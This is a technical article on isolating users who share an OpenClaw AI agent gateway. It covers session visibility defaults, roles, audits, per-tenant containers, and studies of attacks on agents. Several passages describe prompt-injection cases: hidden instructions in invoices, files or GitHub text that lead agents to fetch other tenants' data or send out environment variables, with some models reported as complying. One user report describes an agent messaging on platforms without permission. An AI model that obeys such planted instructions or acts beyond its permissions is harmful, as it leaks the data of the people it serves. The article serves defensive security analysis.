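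The operator can list which agents may reach each other in tools.agentToAgent.allow. The list must name both the agent that sends a request and the agent that answers it. If the list is missing or empty, every agent can reach every other. This is easy to misread, because an empty list of people or groups elsewhere in OpenClaw admits nobody. OpenClaw also removes deleted agents from the list automatically, so an operator who lists two agents and later deletes both unintentionally lets all the remaining agents reach each other. If the agents don't need to communicate, turning agentToAgent off is simpler and doesn't depend on the list.

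### A session key selects a conversation

A session key identifies a conversation, as a file name identifies a file, but it does not prove who is asking. OpenClaw calls it a routing selector and closes reports that treat it as a password.

Making the keys long and secret wouldn't keep Tom out of Maya's sessions, because his agent can list the sessions it is allowed to see, and by default those include hers. The gateway has to check whether Tom may open a session, since knowing its key doesn't show that he has permission.

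liyouqi ran into the same problem. He gave each user a label called tenant_id, stored memory under that label, routed messages by it and added prompt rules telling the agent to answer only within the current tenant's scope. He reports that this didn't work. The label could route messages correctly, but the rule against looking outside the tenant's scope was only an instruction to the model.

OpenClaw's maintainers did accept one report about session keys. A hook is an address where another program, such as a website's contact form, can send the gateway a message. GitLab's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* (2026) describes how a program with a valid hook token could also supply a session key and so place its message in any conversation it chose. The advisory attributes the flaw to accepting a key from outside, not to the keys being predictable. OpenClaw already trusts an operator with every conversation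 on the gateway, but a contact form needs to deliver messages to only one place.

### What else they share

Suppose the friend narrows the session tools and turns off messages between agents. Maya and Tom still share most of the system:

- **Credentials.** In spring 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that OpenClaw kept login tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted files. Anyone who could read those files could take over accounts across all the connected channels.
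- **Memory.** Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) describes an agent's memory as Markdown text files and a local database. If Maya and Tom share an agent, Tom can ask it to remember something false, such as new bank details for one of Maya's suppliers, and the agent may later repeat this to her as fact.
- **Files.** If Tom's agent has an unconfined shell, it may be able to open the files in Maya's workspace.
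- **Plugins.** A plugin that the friend installs for Tom may be able to read Maya's messages as well.
- **The process.** One program serves both of them. An update or a crash interrupts both, and someone who takes over the gateway gets both people's data.

So Maya has to trust Tom to be careful as well as honest. If Tom asks for a skill that turns out to be malicious and his agent has a shell, the attacker may get Maya's credentials too.

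OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for secrets. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, the store isn't encrypted on disk. Encryption would help if somebody stole the disk, but it would do less against a program running as the gateway's user, because the gateway has to be able to decrypt the secrets.

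### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

The same release let several people work with one agent in the same conversation. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* (as of November 2026) describes the feature as meant for people who trust each other. Each session records its creator, who never changes; the owner currently responsible for it; and the participants who have written in it. Reassigning the owner doesn't transfer control over who sees the session, which stays with the creator and the gateway's administrators.

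OpenClaw says that everyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything that agent can do. It calls session ownership and visibility in the sidebar "usability features, not security boundaries". A session can be Shared, Read-only, Suggest or Draft for signed-in colleagues, and somebody used to an online document editor could mistake these settings for access permissions.

Several details could surprise people who trust each other only partly:

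- When someone types in a session that others are watching, the others see the text before it is sent.
- A draft stays out of colleagues' sidebars, but administrators can always see it.
- The creator or an administrator can make a session public. Anyone with its address can then read the existing and future conversation without logging in, although the full results of tool calls stay hidden.
- A session normally keeps using the model account selected when its creator started it. If Tom writes in Maya's session, his requests may go on her bill.

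It may also be hard to tell afterwards who asked for what. A message sent while the agent is working can merge into the current turn, and OpenClaw describes its attribution of turns as best-effort. The list of participants shows that Tom wrote in the session, but not necessarily which words were his. Colleagues can ask each other who wrote what, but Maya and Tom would find that harder to settle if the agent had just sent the museum the wrong price.

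The multi-user documentation recommends "separate agents or separate gateway/host trust boundaries" for people who mustn't reach each other's sessions, tools, credentials or files. Separate agents aren't enough under the default settings. Maya and Tom had separate agents, and Tom's could still read Maya's session.

### Named roles

OpenClaw's documentation from 11 June 2026 doesn't mention named roles. By September they were in place, and an administrator can now give each signed-in person a role that limits four main things:

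- what the person can do with other people's sessions;
- which agents they can use;
- which operator scopes they can hold;
- whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox.

The scope limit only takes rights away. Someone whose login grants read access doesn't gain write access because their role allows it.

OpenClaw's documentation from the end of October gives four values for a person's access to other people's sessions: "none" hides the sessions, "view" lets the person read them, "suggest" also allows suggestions, and "write" lets the person take part. By November there was also "invited", which lets a session's creator or an administrator add someone by selecting their name in a message, so a mention that looks like a notification also grants access.

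Suppose the friend now lets Maya and Tom sign in to the dashboard and gives Tom a strict role. Tom can't see other people's sessions, can use only his own agent, holds only the two scopes for conversations, and must work in a sandbox. OpenClaw then gives him a separate container and workspace from those of other people whose roles require a sandbox. A session he created keeps the sandbox requirement even if somebody later changes his role.

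These limits are much better than the defaults and may be enough for a studio whose members get on well, but the friend has to know about their gaps. The required sandbox confines the shell and file tools, but Code Mode can run code in the gateway's process, and command-line backends such as Claude's run their tools on the host. Some cloud workers also receive the agent's shared GitHub login. OpenClaw tells operators to configure all three before admitting people they don't trust with the host.

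In the published example configuration, the default role, "guest", is sandboxed but can view other people's sessions. An operator who copies it lets every newcomer read complete shared transcripts from every agent, including tool output. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* (as of September 2026) recommends a default role that denies everything for a hardened deployment. If the operator hasn't configured any roles, there is no role boundary.

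OpenClaw describes roles as guardrails for collaboration and says they don't isolate tenants. A person with operator.write can still invoke tools and relay ordinary commands to paired devices across the gateway, regardless of their role's session permissions. Someone with operator.read can see diagnostic records about other people's runs, because roles don't filter those. Roles also apply only to people whose identity the gateway has verified, so someone who once copied the shared token can log in with it and their role will have no effect.

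The gateway is one program that holds both Maya's and Tom's data and checks each request in its own code. Tenant isolation should survive a mistake in one of those checks, but here a single missed check can expose Maya's data to Tom.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits, a security company, examined OpenClaw's code as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers working with maintainers and using AI models to search for bugs. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed fixes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects.

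OpenClaw published a recap of its own audit in September 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, lists 24 confirmed flaws: 2 high-severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Experts at Trail of Bits reviewed the findings of the AI-assisted search. The maintainers fixed all the actionable issues in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release, 2026.7.33 LTS.

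The summary lists four recurring faults but does not describe individual flaws. OpenClaw's earlier advisories and current rules show what such faults look like on a shared gateway.

Permissions can get lost between steps. For example, Tom asks his agent for a report, the agent starts a helper, and the helper schedules a job for the night. If Tom's limits don't travel with the request, the job may run with rights he doesn't have. CVE-2026-33579 was a fault of this kind, in which a chat command didn't pass the caller's scopes to an approval check. According to OpenClaw's October documentation, a helper keeps the sandbox requirement of the person who started the work, even after a role change.

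Models and users can also have more than one name. An operator may bar Tom from an expensive model but leave him able to reach it through an alias. Tom himself may have a Telegram account, a dashboard profile and perhaps a GitHub login. OpenClaw now works out which model an alias refers to before it applies a ban, and it doesn't assume that two accounts with matching IDs belong to the same person.

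The gateway may check one thing and then act on another. For example, it might confirm that Tom can open a session called "museum", then open a different session because somebody deleted the first and reused its name in between. Current rules prevent a version of this for conversations that OpenClaw has taken over from another program. Whoever recreates a deleted session key doesn't get the old conversation.

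Revoking someone's access may not stop work they have already started. Suppose the friend removes Tom's access at noon, while a task Tom started at 11:50 is still running. If the gateway checks permission only at the start, the task can go on reading files until the evening. Changing someone's assigned role now closes their connections immediately, and queued work can't use certain permissions after an administrator removes them. A documented exception remains when Codex runs as a backend without certain safeguards. In that case, a person's accepted input may continue to be processed after they lose access if it has already mixed with other people's work.

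Most faults like these do little harm to a lone owner, since they matter when one person has fewer rights than another. Roles, helpers and shared sessions all add places where the gateway has to keep applying a person's limits correctly. Fixing 24 flaws makes the existing places safer, but the next feature will add new places where those limits must be applied.

The absence of critical findings is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether Maya and Tom can share a gateway. Tom can read Maya's transcript under the default settings, and OpenClaw's trust model doesn't count this as a vulnerability, so an audit that followed that model would not have included it. The programme is also a partnership with OpenAI, where Steinberger now runs a team. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but the published account comes from the project that was examined.

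### Is it a flaw if the documentation warns about it?

OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that its maintainers normally close without action. Those that concern shared gateways include:

- claims that assume hostile users on one shared host or configuration;
- complaints that the session key doesn't check who is asking;
- the default reach of the session tools, and messages between agents;
- an operator reading other people's conversations through the normal interface;
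- prompt injection that doesn't also get past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

If one operator can view another's data on the same gateway, "that is expected in this trust model," according to a copy of the policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.6*.

Steinberger defends this approach on OpenClaw's blog. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports marked critical, it closed 95. He says many amounted to complaints that an agent runs commands or that plugins execute code, and that the maintainers needed a written trust model to tell a real breach from expected behaviour. He also says most of the project's hardening addresses threats from multiple users, which most owners never face.

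These figures show how heavy the load was, but the maintainers themselves decided which reports were invalid. The figures don't show how many of the 746 reports were nonsense and how many described something real that the trust model excludes, such as Tom reading Maya's conversation.

The best-known case in this dispute is *Agents of Chaos* (2026). By Steinberger's account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures". He objects that they gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, and that readers took the results as typical. The paper later added a short acknowledgement that guardrails had been off. He responds to the findings by saying that OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent."

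His complaints about the administrator rights and the disabled guardrails are reasonable. His complaint about the missing sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw runs without one by default, and the setup program's default profile includes a shell that needs no approval.

Critics focus on how people use OpenClaw. AISLE, a security company that advertises how many OpenClaw flaws it has found, says firms are putting it into company Slack workspaces and customer-facing services while its security model is still being written. According to ClawBeat's summary, The Register criticised version 2.0 for making shared use easier while leaving the sandbox off. Features such as owners, drafts, roles and read-only sessions encourage people to share a gateway, and many of them will never open the page on trust boundaries.

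The maintainers are right that a security report should show somebody bypassing a restriction the software is supposed to enforce. Otherwise they would spend their time on reports of administrators using powers they are meant to have. This rule helps them sort reports, but it doesn't reduce the harm to Maya, who didn't choose the settings and may not know that the gateway has a trust model.

The default for session visibility is the hardest part to defend. In February the maintainers issued an advisory about the wide reach of the session tools and narrowed the default. By September the default was wide again, as a documented choice. The wide setting helps someone who runs several agents alone, because one agent can look up what she told another. OpenClaw's audit command already looks for signs that people on a gateway may not trust each other. OpenClaw could narrow the default when those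 signs are present and still let the operator choose the wide setting.

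## How should users who do not trust each other be served?

Maya and Tom should each have their own gateway. If Tom asks his agent for Maya's conversation about the museum, the session tools search his gateway, which never stored it. Her privacy no longer depends on a visibility setting or on one program checking every request correctly.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* (as of July 2026) recommends a complete installation for each tenant (a person or organisation that must be kept apart from the others). Each installation has its own gateway process, credentials, storage, channel accounts and gateway token.

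The accounts are the easiest part to get wrong. If the friend who runs both gateways connects them to the same mailbox, Tom can read Maya's mail through his own gateway. A shared browser profile has the same effect. A shared key for the model provider is less serious, though one of them could run up the other's bill.

Even a single owner may want more than one gateway. *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes a gateway that loaded 14 secrets for 15 agents, so the owner's work agents could see the token for a personal Telegram bot.

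### Fleet cells

The `openclaw fleet` command creates these separate installations, called cells, on one machine with Docker or Podman. OpenClaw's *Fleet* (as of July 2026) labels the command experimental and warns that its options and container settings can change without notice.

Suppose the friend types `openclaw fleet create maya`. The command does roughly the following:

1. It reserves a port on the host, counting up from 19100, and records the new cell.
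2. It creates two folders for Maya. One holds her settings, conversations and workspace, and the other holds the keys that encrypt her saved logins. Someone who copies only the first folder doesn't get the keys.
3. It creates a network for this cell alone, so Tom's container can't connect directly to hers.
4. It starts the container with limits of 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes, and without any special system privileges.
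5. It makes the gateway's port available only on the host's loopback address. To use the dashboard from elsewhere, Maya needs an SSH tunnel, a private network or a proxy.
6. It prints a random gateway token once.

The friend then connects Maya's Telegram bot inside her cell. Tom needs his own bot because Fleet has no shared bot that passes each message to the right tenant.

By default, a cell can connect to anything on the internet, so if a web page manipulates Maya's agent, the agent can still send her files to a stranger. Podman can block outbound traffic with `--network internal`, but that also cuts the gateway off from Telegram and any online model. Fleet rejects this option with Docker, so the friend has to write firewall rules instead. These take more work, but they can allow only the few services Maya uses.

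Fleet also sets no disk limit by default, and the optional limit doesn't cover the folders that hold tenants' data. Tom could fill the host's disk and stop Maya's gateway along with his own. The friend can prevent this with storage quotas on the host.

Fleet never gives a cell access to the Docker socket, so OpenClaw's Docker sandbox for tools presumably doesn't work inside one. In that case, if Tom's agent has a shell, its commands run in the same container as Tom's credentials. The cell protects Maya from those commands, but Tom still needs a short tool list to reduce the risk to his credentials.

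### The isolation ladder

Cells in ordinary containers are the first of three levels of separation, which OpenClaw calls an isolation ladder:

| Rung | What separates the tenants | Which attacker it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | Separate containers on one shared kernel | A curious tenant, or a manipulated agent using the access it already has |
| Stronger container runtime or small virtual machine | An extra layer in front of the host's kernel, or a separate kernel | Someone who tries to break out of a container through a kernel flaw |
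| Separate machines | Separate virtual or physical machines with separate administrators | A hostile tenant, or a host operator whom one of the tenants distrusts |

The first level of isolation is enough for Tom's prying question, but not for an attacker with a working Linux kernel exploit, who could escape one container and read every cell on the host.

For the second rung, OpenClaw suggests gVisor, which intercepts most of the requests a container makes to the kernel and handles them itself, or Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. The friend has to set up either one in Docker or Podman. Fleet's `--runtime` option only chooses between Docker and Podman, so it doesn't do this setup. An easier option on a recent Mac is a free tool, described in clawctl's *AI agents, safely contained*, that creates an Ubuntu virtual machine for each gateway.

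Two designers who sometimes bid for the same museum job probably don't need the third rung, but two law firms on opposite sides of a case might.

No rung changes what happens inside a single gateway. If Maya lets an assistant use her cell, they share a gateway and have all the problems that Maya and Tom had.

### Trust in whoever runs the host

On the first two rungs, the friend can still read Maya's price. A host administrator can open her cell's folders, read her gateway token from the container's settings, replace the software or enter the running container. Storing the encryption keys in a second folder doesn't prevent this, because both folders are on the same host. OpenClaw calls resisting a compromised host a "non-goal".

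The third rung lets Maya choose whom to trust, but she still has to trust someone. If she rents a server, the hosting company's administrators have much the same power over it. If she uses her own laptop, she depends on everyone who can log in to it.

Encryption helps in narrower cases. Kilo, which hosts OpenClaw for customers under the name KiloClaw, encrypts their keys in its database and decrypts them when a customer's virtual machine starts. This protects the keys from someone who steals only the database, but not from Kilo, which runs the machines.

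Maya can reasonably ask the friend who else has access to the host and where the backups go, since a Fleet backup contains both her conversations and her login secrets. If she leaves, she should also ask for her data to be deleted, because removing a cell leaves the data in place unless the operator adds `--purge-data`.

### The case for one shared service

Banks and email companies keep millions of customers separate within shared software, and few customers ask for their own copy. The operator of a shared service can fix a flaw for everyone at once, remove a departing user in one place and keep a single record of who did what. Someone who runs twenty gateways has to update each one and may miss one.

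Separate gateways also don't protect data that tenants reach through a shared system. Suppose twenty employees each have a gateway, but all twenty gateways connect to the customer database with the same company key. Every agent can then read every customer's record, however well the containers are separated. The database has to check each employee's rights with or without separate gateways, and a firm that has built those checks may question whether it also needs twenty gateways.

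This argument is strong, and decisive for some deployments, but it assumes that the checks work as they do in a bank, where a person or an ordinary program chooses what to request. With an agent, the model chooses, which makes the checks harder to get right.

### What the checks must get right

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) formalizes the usual access check. When a person p requests data for a tenant t, the service returns it if t belongs to E(p), the set of tenants that p may see, and refuses otherwise. This rule works when p chooses t, but an agent's model fills in t from everything in its context, including text that an attacker may have written.

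Suppose an accountant is allowed to see 40 clients' accounts and asks her agent about one client. An invoice from that client contains a hidden instruction to fetch another client's accounts, and the agent follows it. The service checks the accountant's rights and returns the data because she is allowed to see it, so one successful injection could retrieve the accounts of all 40 clients.

For Tom, who may see only his own data, E(p) has a single member, and the same rule protects Maya. The problem is therefore worst for staff with broad access, who are often the people a company most wants to have an agent.

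The paper aims to keep the reachable set small and to stop the model's output from changing it. In the accountant's case, the service could tie the conversation to one client when she opens it and remove the client field from the tool, so the model cannot specify another client.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes several related mistakes:

- Tools run with the agent's credentials, so the service applies the agent's rights instead of the user's.
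- Document search ranks results by relevance, and the most relevant document may belong to another tenant.
- A conversation keeps what it has already loaded, and nobody checks the user's rights again on the next turn.
- Some checks run on the user's own computer, where a dishonest user can skip them.

A survey of MCP security, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), recommends that every request carry a token identifying the tenant and that every component, including the search system and the caches, check it. Model servers often reuse cached results for requests that begin with the same text, and the survey cites research on prompts leaking this way. Separate gateways wouldn't prevent such leaks if they shared a model server.

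The service must also refuse a request when it can't tell which tenant the request is for. OSV's *GHSA-9h64-2846-7x7f* (2026) reports that some functions in AxonFlow, a platform that applies policies to agents' requests, returned another tenant's data when the tenant was missing. In another function, an organisation named in the request could override the one from the login. The entry covers eight defects, rates their combined severity at 9.1 out of 10 and credits AxonFlow's own security review with finding them. Version 7.5.0 fixes all eight.

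### GoClaw and AgentCore

GoClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw that serves many tenants from one process. It keeps their sessions, context files and encrypted keys in one PostgreSQL database, separated by user. An operator can grant an MCP server's tools to particular users. An August 2026 copy of GoClaw's project page also lists role-based permissions. The sandbox for running commands is optional.

Its flaws in 2026 included authorization flaws, which matter most when users share a gateway. vuln.today's *Goclaw* reports that, up to version 3.8.5, the gateway gave basic access to any function that nobody had classified and treated people who failed to log in as viewers. Version 3.9.0 reversed both rules. Other authorization flaws followed, including one in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14716* (2026) that affected the code handling incoming requests in versions up to 3.13.0-beta.2. That entry scores the flaw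 2.1 under the newest scoring system but 6.3 under the previous one, so the "low" label is not very reassuring.

TenantGuard (2026), a scanner for this kind of mistake, listed five open GoClaw issues in July. In one, tenants shared the folder that the sandbox could see. In another, a scheduled job could reach a different tenant's agent. The scanner's developer has a product to promote, but he gives the issue numbers, so others can check the claims. GoClaw's developers may have fixed some of the issues since.

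GoClaw's published flaws don't show that it is the worse program, because OpenClaw has had far more. But a similar flaw in Maya's cell would expose only Maya. There seems to be no published independent test of GoClaw's tenant isolation.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a gateway that sits between agents and the services they call. When an operator connects a new service, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that service immediately. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* states that the gateway alone isn't "deny-by-default". If a firm adds its payroll system for the finance team's agent, the marketing team's agent can call it too if it can reach the same gateway.

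AWS's remedy is a policy layer that refuses whatever its rules don't permit. The rules are written in Cedar, a language for permissions. The operator can also use an interceptor, which runs custom code on each request. Having the policy in place before adding the target is safer. A rule that lets an agent call a customer search doesn't by itself limit whose records come back, so the search still needs its own check. AWS's guidance cites no independent test of tenants sharing a gateway under these policies.

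### A test of separate instances

At least one outside assessor has tested whether separate instances keep customers apart. Kilo gives each customer a small virtual machine with its own kernel, storage and network, and uses the customer's login to route them to it. Andrew Storms spent ten days assessing the service in February 2026. According to Kilo, he ran 35 tests that tried to break the separation between customers and 8 live network tests between their environments, and found no way to get from one customer's environment into another's. The work also led to ten security fixes and seven smaller improvements.

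Kilo commissioned the assessment and wrote this account of it, and ten days is a short time to assess a whole platform. Kilo also overstates its isolation when it claims that five layers would all have to fail at once before one customer could reach another's data. *Kiloclaw*, an article from Kilo's hosting provider Fly.io, describes a central system that creates the machines, renews their tokens and sends them updates. An attacker who took over that system probably wouldn't need to break the layers one by one. A host that runs separate instances still has some shared code, and that code needs the most careful testing.

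Even so, this is better evidence than GoClaw or AgentCore currently offers for keeping strangers apart.

### Cost and upkeep

Separate gateways need much more memory:

| Deployment | Memory | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cell | 2 GB | Default limit for each tenant |
| liyouqi's family setup | 1 GB | Limit for each person |
| KiloClaw | 4 GB | Each customer's virtual machine |
| GoClaw | About 35 MB | The whole gateway when idle |

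The last figure comes from an older copy of GoClaw's project page, which lists an idle OpenClaw gateway at over 1 GB. By that estimate, twenty idle OpenClaw gateways would use more than 20 GB. GoClaw's own figure probably leaves out its database, and nobody outside the project seems to have checked either number, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the numbers were somewhat wrong.

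The memory requirement is also growing. KiloClaw began with 3 GB for each customer and moved to 4 GB because newer versions of OpenClaw need more at startup. The operator can't save much by switching off idle gateways, since they have to stay connected to the messaging services and run scheduled jobs.

Fleet makes it easier to maintain many gateways. It upgrades a cell by replacing its container, and restores the old one if the new gateway doesn't respond within about a minute. A response shows only that the gateway is running, so the friend should still send a test message on Telegram. The command `openclaw fleet doctor` checks every cell for missing limits, exposed ports and loose folder permissions.

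Companies can automate the setup. *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes Clawporate, which gives each user a container on Amazon's Fargate service, with separate storage, secrets, web address and gateway token. An employee signs in with a Google account and has a working gateway within a couple of minutes. The article calls Clawporate a production platform but doesn't give the number of users, the running cost or any test results.

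*ADR-002* (2026), a design record for running OpenClaw on the container system Kubernetes, compares both designs and also chooses one gateway per tenant. Its developers accepted a higher basic cost when there are few tenants and more work to gather company-wide statistics. In return, they can upgrade one tenant or undo its upgrade without affecting the others.

For ten people, the extra memory is a small burden compared with the work of building and testing per-user checks, but with thousands of occasional users it can become the larger burden.

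### A family

liyouqi gave each of his relatives a separate container after their shared gateway leaked context between them. Each container has its own folder, token and spending limit for the model. He recommends this setup for groups of 5 to 20. The relatives were asking for blood-pressure records and medication reminders, which people may want to keep private even from family.

He also tried writing his own system to manage the tenants and found it too much work for a family. With plain containers, two commands update everyone's container, and a crash affects only one person.

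His published configuration puts all the containers on one network, so one relative's agent can try to connect to another's gateway, though it would need the token to get in. Fleet's separate networks would prevent that. The first rung is enough for most families, as long as everyone understands that whoever runs the machine can read everything on it. A household that only wants a shared shopping list can use one gateway that holds nothing else.

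### A company team

A team whose members trust each other can share one gateway, which should run on a company machine and use only company accounts.

The firm should run a separate gateway for each group of users who trust each other, which rarely means one per employee. Payroll needs its own gateway, and two teams working for competing clients need one each. For systems that everyone uses, such as the customer database, each employee's agent should connect with that employee's own access rights.

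Some employees will also have an agent at home. The creator of Clawporate lets his personal gateway query his work gateway but not the reverse, so a break-in at work can't spread to his private files. His employer might prefer the opposite arrangement, because anyone who took over the personal gateway could use its access to the work one.

### A public support bot

A shop can't practically run a separate gateway for every website visitor, so its bot should have access to nothing that one visitor could take from another. The bot should run on a different gateway from the staff's, read only public documents, keep a separate session for each visitor, and have no shared memory or tools for reading other sessions.

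If customers want to ask about their orders, the shared design is the right one, but the shop needs per-user checks. The order system should take the customer's identity from a verified login and return only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies. If the bot can't pass on a verified identity, it can send a link to the shop's ordinary login page.

### A hosting business

A hosting company's customers are strangers who can run code on its machines, and some may sign up to attack the others. The company should give each customer at least a separate virtual machine and have outsiders test its routing and management systems. Customers who don't trust the company's administrators need a machine that somebody else runs.

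Fleet isn't meant for this. It manages a single host and has no billing or customer portal, so the company would have to build and run the management layer itself. According to *Kiloclaw*, failed setups sometimes left behind storage volumes that staff had to clean up by hand, and Kilo had to spread its machines across every available region to find enough capacity.

GoClaw would be far cheaper to run, but the August copy of its project page lists a licence that forbids commercial use. A hosting business would need separate permission, as well as much better evidence that GoClaw keeps tenants isolated from each other.

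## How well do these restrictions work in practice?

Most advice on restricting a gateway follows from how the software is built. Experiments can show how often attacks succeed against a working agent and how much ordinary work a restriction blocks. Two research groups ran such tests on OpenClaw in 2026, but both mainly measured whether the model refused or an added safety layer intervened, and neither compared a long tool list with a short one.

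### Two controlled tests of OpenClaw

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tried 47 attacks on OpenClaw with each of six models. The attacks included disguised commands, requests for files outside the agent's folder, instructions hidden in documents, and attempts to gain administrator rights. The researchers ran every attack twice, first on OpenClaw alone and then with an approval layer they had written. The layer compares each tool call with patterns of known attacks and holds back risky calls until a person approves them.

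The published rates correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

| Model | Successful attacks out of 47, OpenClaw alone | With the approval layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 15 | 13 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 24 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39 | 38 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the approval layer. Across all six models, 156 of 282 attempts succeeded against OpenClaw alone, and the approval layer stopped only 18 of those.

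The results for OpenClaw alone mostly measure the model's refusals. The results with the approval layer also include the calls that its rules caught, but they don't measure human judgement, because Shan and colleagues left testing with real approvers for future work. A busy owner might have approved some of the calls that the layer held back.

In one scenario, the researchers asked the agent to summarise a file containing hidden instructions to send the machine's environment variables to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused in both runs, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the hidden instructions in both runs, even with the approval layer on. An agent like the contract reader, whose only tool is `read`, couldn't have sent anything, whichever model it used. The study didn't test such an agent, so this is an inference from the agent's design.

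The paper's abstract also gives an average defence rate of 17% against "sandbox escape", but this figure shows little about OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. The sandbox in this test was a folder the agent was supposed to stay in, not a container. Without the approval layer, the researchers logged commands that reached outside the folder but didn't block them. The test ran three scenarios on six models, and 3 of the 18 attempts were blocked. One scenario was a plain request to read a system log, which an owner might well want.

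*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) misquotes the 17% figure as the average over all 47 scenarios. The actual average for OpenClaw alone, across the six models, is about 45%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, tested a safety package they had written for OpenClaw. It has three parts: a skill containing safety rules for the agent, a plugin that tightens settings and looks for known threats, and a second OpenClaw agent, the "watcher", that follows the session and can pause it to ask the user. They ran 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, on a single model, GLM-5. ClawKeeper blocked 17 or 18 of the 20 attacks (85% or 90%) in every category. Seven existing add-ons blocked 45% to 70% in the categories they covered.

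The published results don't include OpenClaw without any add-on, so they don't show how many attacks GLM-5 would have refused by itself. The researchers also wrote the defence and the attacks. Their score measures written rules, tighter settings and requests for confirmation together, so it's impossible to tell how much the tighter settings contributed.

The watcher also has to be trustworthy. It receives the session's contents and installs skills and plugins on the gateway it watches, so whoever controls it is in effect an operator.

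Neither study reports how many ordinary tasks its defence blocked. Liu and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if it left legitimate functions working, but they give no separate figure for defences that broke them. In Shan and colleagues' test, an agent that refused every request would have scored 100%. They report that checking the patterns takes less than 50 milliseconds per tool call, but this measures delay, not how many tasks were blocked.

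### Permissions under a penetration test

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. These tests come closer to measuring how well permissions work, because the team's targets included both the command allowlist and the container.

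The first product reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. It could run only commands on an allowlist, which its developers had built from commands the agent often used in benchmark tests. They had also banned some dangerous options. The list kept the agent useful, but some of the permitted programs could start other programs. The testers used these programs to run code of their choice, then found that the container could reach cloud storage holding copies of customers' code. The developers had assumed that a program normally used for harmless tasks could do no harm. An OpenClaw owner makes the same assumption if she allowlists a program without restricting its arguments.

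Human approval failed in the same product. The agent started work only after someone tagged a bug report, and the developers treated the tag as consent to everything the agent did next. The testers hid instructions in text that GitHub doesn't display but the agent reads, so even a careful person could have approved a report that looked harmless.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run Python code. Its container had no limits on outbound connections, and files from one run could still be there during a later run, possibly one belonging to another customer.

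The results support the advice to use a container without network access as a second defense behind a command allowlist, since weak containment made the break-in worse in both products. However, two products from 2025 can't represent all agents, and a penetration test shows that a way in exists without measuring how often attackers would find it.

### What these tests miss

The tests mostly check for obviously dangerous actions, such as stealing keys or deleting files. The calendar assistant could do neither, so it would probably score well, even though an injected invitation could make it misuse a tool the owner had allowed. A test would catch this only if it checked who received the event.

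Real attackers also change their approach when something fails, but Shan and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks with at most three conversational turns each. The GitHub assistant that the IBM team tested replied in detail even when an attack failed, and an attacker could have practised on their own repository before attacking a valuable one.

Zheng and colleagues summarise two studies that suggest how much persistence can help attackers. In one, attackers planted instructions in the agent's workspace over several steps and succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that resisted single-turn attacks well. The other tested a live OpenClaw installation, where tampering with the agent's capabilities, identity or stored knowledge raised attack success from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. These figures are second-hand, but they support denying write access to agents that read strangers'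 text.

The test settings also differ from a real deployment in ways that can overstate or understate the risk. In many of Shan and colleagues' scenarios, the attack arrives as the user's own request, so the tests leave out the protection that pairing and sender allowlists would provide. This overstates the risk for a gateway that only its owner can message. But a real gateway may hold months of mail and memory and serve several people, which gives an attacker more to exploit than a test folder does.

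### What practitioners recommend

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied what OpenClaw's users say about security. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and identified 162 that raised a concrete security concern. From the comments on those posts they extracted 543 suggestions for defence:

| Type of suggestion | Share of the 543 |
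|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% |
| Isolation, such as containers and virtual machines | 17% |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% |
| Care with skills, plugins and other outside code | 12% |
| Managing passwords and keys | 10% |
| Human approval | 10% |
| Reducing network exposure | 10% |

One commenter, for example, advised giving the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes to code.

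These percentages are shares of the suggestions commenters made and don't measure how well any of the defences work. Network exposure may account for only 10% of suggestions because loopback is already the default for an ordinary installation, or because commenters found other problems more interesting. The 543 suggestions come from only 315 comments, so somebody who listed five defences counted five times. The researchers acknowledge that public posts overrepresent visible failures and leave out most of what happens inside companies.

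The researchers also classified the problems that people reported, adding 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. Of 521 weaknesses, 35.3% concerned access. In one report, a user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers didn't check whether such reports described real, exploitable flaws.

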